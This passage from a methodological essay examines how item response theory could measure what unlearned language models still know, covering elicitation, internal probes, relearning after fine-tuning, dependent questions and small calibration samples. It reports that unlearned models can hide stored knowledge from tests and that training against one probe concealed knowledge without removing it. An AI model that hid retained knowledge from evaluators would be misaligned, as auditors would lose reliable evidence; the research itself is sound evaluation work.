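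The option parameters may also be unstable. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, found that rankings of the wrong options differed noticeably between sets of human test data, even with more than 9,000 completed tests in each. They suggest that rarely chosen options may be responsible. Fei and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the probability of every option instead of only the chosen one, but that requires access to the probabilities.

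### Setting aside broken models

If a model's output does not depend on the question, no scoring formula can recover knowledge from it, so the model should not get a θ. Khan and colleagues show why mixing broken models with working ones is misleading. They produced 234 unlearned models that handle images and text, and compared each with a never-trained reference. They measured the distance between the two by adding the difference in accuracy on the forget set to the difference on the retain set.

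The researchers required three checks before interpreting any result. The original model had to have memorised the forget set, with no duplicate questions in the retain set. The scoring rule had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the training code had to do what they intended. While checking the scoring, they found a rule that accepted the correct letter anywhere in a reply. One damaged model listed several letters in its answers, so this rule gave it 90% instead of 67%.

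These checks do not remove broken models. After scoring, Khan and colleagues classified the 64 models with less than 70% accuracy on the retain set as broken. Among these, a lower forget-set score almost always meant a greater distance from the reference, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Among the other 170 models, a lower score generally meant a smaller distance, with a correlation of 0.47. Part of these correlations arises because the distance includes the forget-set score, but a lower score was still a good sign only in the working models.

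Researchers using item response theory could apply a similar cutoff before estimating θ. Accuracy on retained questions in the same format is a better criterion than fluency. After gradient ascent with the drift penalty, Llama-3-8B could hardly write, with a fluency score of only 1.01. But it still got 56.3% of UNCD's cyberattack questions and 55.7% of MMLU right, so its choice of letters clearly depended on what it knew.

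The cutoff should also account for the original model's score, since a 70% cutoff would exclude many small models before any unlearning. Researchers should report how many of each method's models the cutoff excludes, because a method that often destroys the model would otherwise look better than it is.

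## Knowledge that the questions do not reach

An unlearned model can answer fluently, without refusing or favoring particular answer letters, and still store facts that its answers do not show. Its answers depend on its weights and on elicitation, the methods used to get the model to show what it knows. These include the wording of the question, the answer format, any examples in the prompt, and any further training before the test. An item response scale measures what a model can answer under one form of elicitation.

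*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes how far a model's test score can be from what its weights store. Łucki and colleagues took a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and used representation misdirection to lower its score to 29.9%. After they trained it further on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%. If the questions are equally difficult and the guessing floor is 0.25, the three scores correspond to θ values of 0.10, −2.66 and −0.01. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of the −2.66 estimate is only about 0.28 logits.

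A critic can fairly say that the estimate of −2.66 is precise but wrong. More questions would narrow the interval around it without bringing it closer to what the weights store.

θ measures what knowledge can be accessed under stated conditions, not what the model stores. That is enough for a company that offers a model only through a chat window and wants to know what customers can get out of it by asking. A developer who publishes the weights needs to know more, because anyone can train them further. For someone who has asked a company to erase personal data, the storage itself may matter. A reported θ is therefore incomplete without a description of how the knowledge was elicited.

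Ordinary models also store more than they express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Two right phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives a value of 0.83. Each answer's score can come from the model's output probabilities (external knowledge) or from its internal activity (internal knowledge).

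One study tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. A simple classifier, trained on other questions to recognise right answers from the models' internal activity, detected on average 40% more knowledge than could be detected from the output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A gap between stored and expressed knowledge therefore doesn't prove that unlearning has hidden something, unless the gap is larger than in the original model.

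### Evidence from inside the model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* looks for traces of the forget set in a model's activity. A simple classifier uses the activity that a text produces to predict whether the text belongs to the forget set. The paper defines residual knowledge as the information about this yes-or-no label that the original and unlearned models share, which can be at most 1 bit.

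On TOFU, the estimated lower bound on the information left in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after negative preference optimization and 0.08 after representation misdirection. For a model retrained without the forget set, it was 0.002 bits, so the classifier was not just picking up differences in topic or style.

These bits measure how well a model recognises the forget set, not how much of its content the model retains. A model trained to output "I don't know" for questions about certain authors has to recognise those authors, even if it has lost every fact about them. The measure is still informative about the risk that fine-tuning will restore the knowledge. In three model families, its correlation with the success of later attempts to do so was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test for traces of training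 data.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, get closer to the facts themselves. Their Unlearning Depth Score uses three models: the original, the unlearned model and the never-trained reference. All three read the same question and answer. The researchers copy the reference's activity at one layer into the original model and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. A large fall means that the original stores something at that layer which the reference lacks. They then repeat the step with the unlearned model's activity:

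erased share at a layer = fall with the unlearned model / fall with the reference

Each layer's share is limited to between 0 and 1. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by the fall the reference causes at each layer. Suppose the reference causes falls of 1.0 and 0.5 at two layers, and the unlearned model causes falls of 0.2 and 0.4. The shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is (1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5, or 0.40. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model has no more of it than the reference.

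Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models trained without part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.15 when trained without 10% of the set, 0.50 without half of it, and 1, by definition, without any of it. Researchers could check θ in much the same way, since a model trained on half of the forget set should have a θ between those of the reference and original models.

The researchers also compared 20 metrics in two tests. The first used 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set, and measured how well each metric distinguished these models from the other half. The second used 150 unlearned models from eight methods and measured how stable each metric was when the researchers compressed the weights or trained the models on the forget set again. The table shows some of the results, with 1 as the best value in both columns.

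| Metric | Separates models with and without the knowledge | Stable after brief further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Logit lens (reads words directly from inner layers) | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.20 |

After one round of training, the truth ratio changes far more for unlearned models than for the reference model, which reveals a weakness in the metric. A θ calculated from answers would probably share this weakness, because it also depends only on output.

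The depth score also has limits. The comparison used one small model and one benchmark, and because the score is capped at 1, it can't show when unlearning goes too far. A simplified version that needs no reference ranks unlearned models almost identically to the full score (rank correlation 0.994), but it has no fixed end points.

Depth also varied with the type of question. In one model that had learned to answer "I don't know", depth was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for questions with other answers, such as names and titles. Someone who looked only at the yes-or-no questions would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

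### What returns after further training

Further training is the most direct test of whether a model still stores the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be guessed from the first group. For knowledge from the models' original training, this restored 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also warn that testing unlearning on knowledge taught in an extra round of training, as TOFU does, may make it look more robust than it is.

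A related measure is the number of training steps a model needs to relearn the material. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applied it to speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. The models relearned their first language faster than control models that had never been trained on it. They lost that advantage without the contribution of their earliest layers.

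Slow relearning, however, does not prove deletion. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that had learned an artificial grammar and were then trained in a way that suppressed some of its rules. The longer this second training lasted, the more steps the networks needed to relearn the rules. For the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because the networks first had to undo the suppression. An unlearned model could therefore relearn a fact more slowly than the reference learns it, even though the unlearned model's weights still hold traces of the fact.

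Researchers disagree about which training text brings knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025) found that models recovered more knowledge when the text was closer in topic to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery to sentence form. Sentences with the same structure about different people restored the answers, while text about the same people in another format did not. If form matters this much, some of the apparent recovery could come from practice in the style of the test.

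### Tests that teach the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows that this worry is justified. The researchers trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover and must have learned patterns that the questions share. The same gain in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

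Prompts can also carry information. One kind of test adds an automatically optimised prefix of 100 tokens to every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Marking the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix has room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contains them. The researchers also optimised a prefix on a model that had memorised the WMDP biology test. That prefix raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is an extreme case, because the memorised answers were available to copy, but it shows that a prompt can supply answers as well as uncover them.

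The answer format also affected the score. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. They recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and test models in the formats people will use.

A small replication in 2026 raises a similar doubt about the recovered answers. One unlearned Llama-3-8B rose from 28% to 70% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the original model's 73%, after training on school mathematics, which could hardly have taught it virology. In a separate test, the researcher altered the internal activity of two unlearned models and read some of the answers that changed from wrong to right. The model's explanation supported its choice in only 40% to 47% of them. The figure was only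 60% to 63% for answers that had been right all along, so poor explanations were common in these models anyway.

The most useful control is to give the never-trained reference the same further training and subtract its gain. If an unlearned model gains 2 logits on the untrained facts and the reference gains 0.5, at most 1.5 logits can be attributed to returning knowledge. This subtraction is possible with TOFU but not with WMDP.

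### Whether a score forecasts recovery

Psychometricians judge an entrance exam partly by its predictive validity, which is whether its scores predict later results. The decisive test of an unlearning measure is whether a score taken before further training predicts what knowledge returns afterward.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* ran this test on an internal measure called J-Access. The researchers asked questions about a forgotten author without naming the author, and kept only those where the model did not produce the name. They translated the activity in the model's middle and later layers into words and checked whether the top ten included part of the name. J-Access is the share of questions where the top ten did, rescaled so that the reference scores 0 and the original model scores 1. It is calculated like the retained share in the earlier sections, but from internal activity instead of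 answers.

They applied it to 398 unlearned models from eight methods, all tested on TOFU. In 85% of the models, the share of questions with a hidden name was higher than in the reference, and the median J-Access was 0.69. They then retrained a subset of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The reference received the same training. They counted a fact as revived if the model's answer again overlapped enough with the right one, and they subtracted the reference's revival rate.

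| What J-Access had to forecast | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Revival, all retrained models | 0.35 |
| Revival, models from the same method | 0.45 |
| Number of steps to recover | −0.70 |
| Revival, only models that had passed a forgetting test | 0.18 |

The forecast for whole models is useful, especially for predicting how fast they recover. But it is weakest for the models in the last row, whose answers already suggest successful forgetting, and auditors need it most for these models.

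J-Access was almost no use for predicting which individual facts would return after retraining. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.504 in the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance and 0.555 in a second analysis. The probability of the right answer before retraining was a slightly better predictor, at 0.582. The researchers suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by all the facts, that training on a few authors reopens it for the rest, and that chance events during training decide which facts come back first.

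Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, had much more success with single facts, in a model that had not gone through unlearning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the code numbers of 800 medical terms, 50 times each, and then taught it the codes. Codes that the model had given correctly at least once took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn, compared with 11.4 for the others. One likely reason for their greater success is that they trained the model on the same facts they tested, whereas the J-Access test concerned facts left out of the retraining.

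J-Access also failed as a training target. When the researchers penalised a high score during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the revival rate rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder for J-Access to detect without removing it. For the same reason, developers of an unlearning method should not train on the items used to estimate θ or use them to choose settings.

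Which method removes the most knowledge depends on the internal measure used. In the next table, less remaining knowledge shows as a lower number in the first and last columns and a higher number in the middle one.

| Method | Information decomposition (bits) | Unlearning Depth Score | J-Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
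| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

A different method does best in each column. Part of the disagreement must come from the settings, since each method's depth score comes from one well-tuned model, while its J-Access value is a median over many. On the same models, J-Access and the depth score agreed fairly well, with a correlation of −0.72. Still, no internal measure is yet a standard for checking θ, which is another reason to check θ against recovery.

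### A matching test of θ

Nobody appears to have run such a test on θ. TOFU has the necessary parts, and a study could go as follows.

1. Produce many unlearned models with several methods and settings, and train a reference without the forget set.
2. Divide the forgotten authors into two groups. Use calibrated items about the second group to estimate each model's residual knowledge, θ(unlearned) − θ(reference).
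3. Train all the models, including the reference, on facts about the first group.
4. At regular intervals, estimate θ again from other items about the second group, with the item parameters unchanged.
5. Check whether the first estimate forecasts how far above the retrained reference each model ends, and how soon it gets there.

The outcome should be the final level, not the gain. A model that starts low has more room to rise, so arithmetic alone could make a low θ predict a large gain. The items used before and after should also differ, because a quirk of a shared item could affect both estimates and create a correlation.

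Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's statistical method would suit the question of speed. It models the rate at which an event occurs, here a model's recovery to half of the original's advantage over the reference:

rate at time t = baseline rate at time t × exp(γr)

Here r is the residual knowledge before retraining, and γ is estimated from the data. If γ is 0.5, each additional logit multiplies the rate of recovery by 1.65. If γ is indistinguishable from 0, θ may still describe access, but an auditor cannot use it to predict how quickly the knowledge could return.

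θ should also have to beat simpler predictors. On one fixed test it closely tracks the percentage of right answers, so it may forecast recovery no better than that percentage does. The study would need enough models that look successfully unlearned, too. Detecting a correlation of 0.35 with a power of 80% takes about 60 models, and detecting one of 0.18 takes about 240.

J-Access's failure with single facts matters less for θ, which is one number per model and doesn't measure knowledge of particular facts. Item difficulties predict which facts a model at a given θ should know, but if a shared route reopens, the model won't necessarily recover the easy items first.

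### Adding elicitation to the scale

Psychometricians have a standard way to handle test conditions. When several examiners mark the same essays, some are stricter than others, and the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, adds a term for the examiner's severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this model to the evaluation of language models and points out that the comments being rated, the survey items and the raters then share one logit scale. For unlearning, the extra term would describe the elicitation:

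logit P = θ − b + e

Suppose e is 0 for a plain question and 0.5 when the prompt includes worked examples. A language model at θ = −1 then has a 27% chance of correctly answering an item with b = 0 without the examples and a 38% chance with them. Once researchers know e, they can compare a model tested with examples to one tested without them.

This does not yet uncover hidden knowledge. If e is the same for every language model, it cancels in the subtraction:

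[θ(unlearned) + e] − [θ(reference) + e] = θ(unlearned) − θ(reference)

When knowledge is suppressed, better elicitation helps the unlearned model more than it helps the reference, which has no suppressed knowledge to uncover. An item response model with one elicitation term shared by both cannot represent this difference, because it treats residual knowledge as the same under every condition.

The alternative is to estimate a separate θ for each model under each condition. The next table gives an invented example.

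| Model | θ with plain questions | θ with stronger elicitation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlearned | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reference | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual knowledge | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The retained share is 3% with plain questions and 53% with stronger elicitation. A single shared e would give both conditions the same residual, at about the average of 0.85 logits, which is wrong for both.

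Zhang and colleagues used separate estimates of models' ability in each language to look for local knowledge that weaker language skills might hide. They subtracted ability in English from ability in the local language on questions about local culture, then subtracted the same difference on questions that need no such knowledge. For Chinese, the average differences were +0.48 and −0.44 logits, so local knowledge was 0.92 logits more accessible in Chinese than general skill in the language would suggest. The result was positive for 98% of model-language pairs.

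The same double subtraction would help with WMDP, because it doesn't need a reference model that was never trained on the forget-set material. Researchers could measure how much θ rises under stronger elicitation on the forget-set items and compare that with the rise on the retain-set items. A much larger gain on the forget set would suggest that unlearning had suppressed knowledge of that material, provided that the elicitation did not teach the answers.

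### When one additive term is enough

A shared e is enough if a change of conditions moves every model by the same number of logits on every item. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether the shift is the same for every model, using coding agents. These combine a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. The scaffold corresponds to the elicitation. Bulut wrote an agent's ability as the sum of a model term, a scaffold term and a term for the pair, then checked whether the pair term was necessary.

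Bulut found a small interaction between model and scaffold in both benchmarks studied. It accounted for 9% of the variance in ability over 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and 4% over 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut also predicted held-out runs from their model and scaffold, both of which appeared in other runs. The average error was 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also supports treating ability as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. Its model abilities, estimated from runs in many scaffolds, correlated at 0.974 with abilities from one fixed scaffold.

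An additive model therefore works well for ranking coding agents, but it may not work well for measuring residual knowledge, even if unlearned models behaved like ordinary ones. The pair effects had standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.31 logits, and the subtraction includes one such effect for the unlearned model and another for the reference. With the smaller figure, the two effects would typically differ by about 0.4 logits. Individual cases can be worse, as with one company's scaffold that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o reached only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

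Unlearning should make the pair effects larger, because it changes how one model responds to particular kinds of question. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, for instance, new paraphrases exposed facts that the old wordings did not. The assumption about items can fail too. Lee and colleagues found that the model that had learned to say "I don't know" stored names almost intact but not yes-or-no answers, so stronger elicitation would probably help more with the names. Even a separate θ for each condition would then mix two effects, and names and yes-or-no answers would need separate scales.

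The additive model can be tested only if the same models appear under several conditions. In the SWE-bench data, 93 of 111 models had run in just one scaffold, so it was hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance over all runs, but only 14% among the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly. An unlearning study should therefore apply every form of elicitation to the original model, the unlearned models and the reference.

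*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as examiners, suggests using two methods for different parts of such a study. Generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores among its sources, can show how many prompts and runs are needed. The many-facet model can then identify prompts that are unusually hard or easy and adjust the scores for them. If a model's gain from stronger elicitation differs from the reference's by more than the standard errors allow, the study should report a separate θ for each condition instead of one adjusted θ.

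## How precise the estimate can be

Every extra θ, whether for a topic, a wording or a form of elicitation, has to be estimated from the same limited data. School and psychological tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, whereas language model benchmarks have many questions and few models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of individual answers that covers more than 160,000 items but only 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou and colleagues, used 12 models and 41,871 items.

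Adding questions makes the estimate of a model's ability (θ) more precise, but only adding models does the same for an item's difficulty and discrimination. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*) found that the error in ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and the error in item parameters with the square root of the number of models. If half the models answer an item correctly, its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.04 logits with 3,000 independent models and 0.58 with 12.

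### What few models do to the item parameters

With real data, nobody knows the true abilities, so it is hard to tell when an estimate is wrong. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore simulated answer tables under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three common item response models, and compared four ways of estimating the parameters:

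- marginal maximum likelihood, the standard calibration method, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples of the parameters and favours values that fit the answers
- variational inference, which speeds this up by fitting a simpler distribution to the parameters
- a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which trains two networks side by side, one for the models and one for the items.

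The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but their item parameters and model rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, had adopted variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood would not scale to their data. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) then found that variational inference was orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo and just as accurate. The newer simulations show that this accuracy does not carry over to every population of language models.

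A population of models for unlearning research would probably be small and far from normally distributed. Models that know the forget set would form one cluster, and models that successfully unlearned it or were never trained on it would form another near the guessing floor. The second cluster is harder to calibrate. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 models but still excluded the very weakest because such models destabilise the three-parameter estimates. Unlearning researchers can't exclude very weak models, because those are the ones they want to measure.

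Discrimination is especially hard to estimate reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that if an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few models, perfect separation often happens by chance. The researchers regularise the estimates by adding a prior, an assumption about which values are typical, for each item's discrimination and intercept (which combines discrimination and difficulty), so that an extreme estimate needs strong evidence.

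When they compared two halves of their models, the top 25 items on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept 28% of their discrimination without these priors and 68% with them. On HarmBench, the share rose from 38% to 76%. Even with the priors, the reported standard errors are too small. The standard error of θ is inversely proportional to discrimination, so if the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, a reported standard error of 0.20 logits should be 0.29. At 28%, it should be 0.71. This error affects adaptive tests most, because they select items with high estimated discrimination.

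More flexible item response models need even more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried a four-parameter version, which lets an item's curve level off below 100%. It had up to about 5,000 parameters to estimate from only about 170 language models, and it sometimes fitted worse than the three-parameter version. A correct fit could not be worse, because the four-parameter version includes the three-parameter version as a special case. Small studies of four-choice questions would do better to fix the guessing floor at 0.25 than to estimate it for each item.

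### Who can take the test

Saving checkpoints during unlearning is a cheap way to get more test-takers, but checkpoints from the same run are near-copies. A formula from survey research, Kish's design effect, estimates how much information such groups lose:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose each of eight unlearning runs is a group of four checkpoints, and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is 3.7, so the 32 checkpoints provide about as much information as 9 independent models.

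UNCD's synthetic students add no new models either. Asking one model the same questions repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, does not create another test-taker. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging a model's repeated answers to each question before calculating a standard error.

Large collections of unlearned models are more promising. *Measure, Don't Optimize* had 398, made with eight methods. If models made with the same method had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9 and the collection would give about as much information as 68 independent models, or less if the models also shared an original model. Even much larger collections can have this dependence. Takayama and Shimizu analysed 6,544 entries from two public collections of MMLU results. When they plotted ability against the average probability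 of the right answer, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

A good test is to leave out one unlearning method or one original model at a time and check whether the item parameters still work for the omitted models. Li, Tang and colleagues did this with families of ordinary models and found that the parameters transferred reasonably well. Pooling unlearned models from several laboratories would require each model's answer to each question, the kind of data that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends publishing by default.

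### Twenty questions about one author

Questions can also overlap in what they measure. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author, so it probably violates local independence. A model that still knows where an author was born is more likely to remember the titles of that author's books than its overall θ suggests.

The 10% forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 400 questions then give as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.2 times as large. If all the questions matched the model's ability and guessing were impossible, the standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.22 logits. Writing more questions about the same authors would hardly help, because an unlimited number would give only as much information as 20/0.2 = 100 independent questions.

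The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but other datasets have similar correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses in groups of 20 and found that they gave only as much information as 407 independent responses. Miller calculated standard errors with and without grouping for three benchmarks. The table gives the approximate correlations that those standard errors imply.

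| Data | Grouped by | Average group size | Correlation (ρ) | Increase in standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | passage | 16.4 | 0.54 | 3.05 times |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | problem | 10 | 0.28 | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.10 times |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 2.43 times |
| TOFU, 10% forget set | author | 20 | 0.20 (assumed) | 2.19 times |

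Miller's figures include differences in difficulty between passages or problems, which a calibrated scale already accounts for. The correlation left after fixing θ and difficulty could therefore be lower.

Whether to apply the correction depends on the claim. *GYROval* (2026), citing work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, notes that the need for clustering depends on how researchers drew the sample, not just on whether answers correlate. TOFU's questions cover every author in the forget set, so the uncorrected standard error is about right for an auditor who wants to know whether one model still remembers those 20 authors. A researcher who claims that a method would work equally well on other authors needs the larger, corrected error.

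Even the corrected figure may be too small, because it rests on only 20 authors. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors of this kind. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. TOFU's 1% forget set has only two authors, so it can't support a general claim about authors.

Miller shows that comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error when the same questions are hard for both, so subtracting the reference can recover some precision. If the unlearned model and the reference each have a standard error of 0.22 and their errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of residual knowledge is 0.31. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it is 0.22. But unlearning may remove knowledge of some authors and not others. The reference does not share this pattern, so the subtraction cannot cancel it.

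### Repairing the dependence

Psychometricians call a group of questions that share a text or topic a testlet. A testlet model adds a term for each combination of language model and group:

logit(P) = θ − b + γ

For TOFU, γ would describe how much better or worse a language model does on questions about one author than its θ predicts. The γ terms average zero, and the analyst estimates their spread from the answers. When about half the answers are correct, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits. If the spread is zero, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

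The testlet model corrects the standard error but does not supply the missing information. It can also show how evenly an unlearning method removes knowledge. If researchers estimate the spread across authors separately for original and unlearned models, a larger spread after unlearning suggests that the models retained more knowledge of some authors than others.

*AI Cartography* (2026) shows that items testing unrelated facts can also be dependent if they share a feature, such as the answer format, that some models exploit or fail because of. If several unlearned models favour the letter B, their answers to the questions where B is correct will be related. Grouping the items by author would not reveal this, so researchers should also compare pairs of items that have the same correct letter.

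Writing the questions differently can prevent some of the dependence. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduces HANKER, a program that turns the forget and retain sets into knowledge graphs. Each link in a graph is one fact, such as Harry Potter attending Hogwarts School. HANKER deletes facts that appear in both sets, because the model should still know them. A language model then writes questions about each remaining fact, using the original passage as context.

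They applied it to MUSE, which has only 100 test questions for a large body of text.

| MUSE text | Facts found | Facts left after removing overlap | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

Removing the shared facts affects the size of the estimate as well as its precision. Including them raised one measure of memorisation, based on word overlap, from 19.7% to 26.1%, because knowledge the model was supposed to keep was counted as a failure to forget. HANKER also found far more remembered answers than MUSE's own test, but mostly because it used hundreds of times as many questions.

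HANKER also creates new groups of related questions, because it generates about four per fact. If questions about the same fact had a correlation of 0.5, the 69,609 news questions would provide about as much information as 27,000 independent ones. When test length is limited, it is better to ask one question about each of many facts. The graph also shows which facts concern the same person or place, so researchers could use it to define testlets. The quality of the facts is a bigger worry. A manual check found that 76% of the extracted news facts and only 61% of the book facts were accurate. The answers were more reliable, with 91% of the news answers and 84% of the book answers consistent with the source text.

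### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

Researchers can also get more information from each question by recording how probable the model considers the right option. In Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model, a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct answer. They fit an ordinary two-parameter curve by choosing the parameters that make the sum of

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

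as large as possible. Here q is the recorded probability and P is the value that the curve predicts. For a plain right or wrong answer, q is 1 or 0 and the formula is the usual log-likelihood, so both kinds of data can go into one calibration.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 models with right-wrong answers improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 further right-wrong models. But adding a few models with right-wrong answers to a population with probabilities made the estimates less precise, because the method gives both kinds of data equal weight. The size of the gain depends on how much the probabilities vary, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that variation for the simulation instead of measuring it on real models.

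Scoring a model by the probability it gives the right option, rather than by whether its answer is right, could help most when the model performs close to chance. On 100 four-choice questions, the total score of a model that guesses blindly typically varies by 4.3 points through luck. If the model's probability for the right option typically differs from 0.25 by 0.15, the sum of those probabilities varies by only 1.5. Right-wrong scoring would need about eight times as many questions to be as precise.

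A model's estimated ability can depend on whether the estimate uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer options or only whether its choices are right. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of data for 22 models on MMLU, and the right-wrong records tended to give higher estimates. In an extreme case, a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each wrong option 0.2 on every item, so it always chooses correctly. If every item has b = 0 and a discrimination of 1, the estimate of θ is infinite from its choices but −0.41 from its probabilities.

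Many unlearning methods directly lower the probability of the right answer, so a model can seem to have forgotten a fact while still ranking the right option first. Researchers should score the original, unlearned and reference models in the same way. If probabilities and choices give different estimates, they should report both.

### What to report

A standard error is meaningful only if the item response model fits the data. Li, Tang and colleagues measured fit with RMSEA, which describes how far the patterns in the answers depart from those the fitted model implies. Values below 0.05 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. Their own calibrations scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on five benchmarks. For Polo and colleagues' method, which estimates up to 15 abilities from 395 models, they obtained values in the hundreds, which suggests that the calculation failed.

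A model can fit well overall even when some items depend on each other. Q3 checks each pair of items by correlating their residuals, which are the answers minus the fitted model's predicted probabilities. Li, Tang and colleagues found values above 0.20 in only about 1% of pairs on two ordinary benchmarks. But in TOFU's 10% forget set, fewer than 5% of all pairs concern the same author, so dependence among them could have little effect on the overall figures, and their average Q3 needs to be checked separately.

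Estimation error alone also produces some correlation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore simulates independent answers, analyses them in the same way as the real ones, and flags a pair only if its correlation is larger than 95% of the simulated correlations.

A study that reports residual knowledge in logits should give at least the following:

- The calibration population, including the number of models, how many original models and unlearning methods they come from, and how their abilities are distributed.
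- The item clusters, including the number of authors, facts or passages, the number of questions about each, and the correlation within them.
- The standard error of residual knowledge itself, with a note on whether it allows for clusters and for error in the item parameters, and whether the claim extends beyond the facts tested.
- The fit, both overall and for pairs of items in the same cluster, calculated separately for ordinary and unlearned models.
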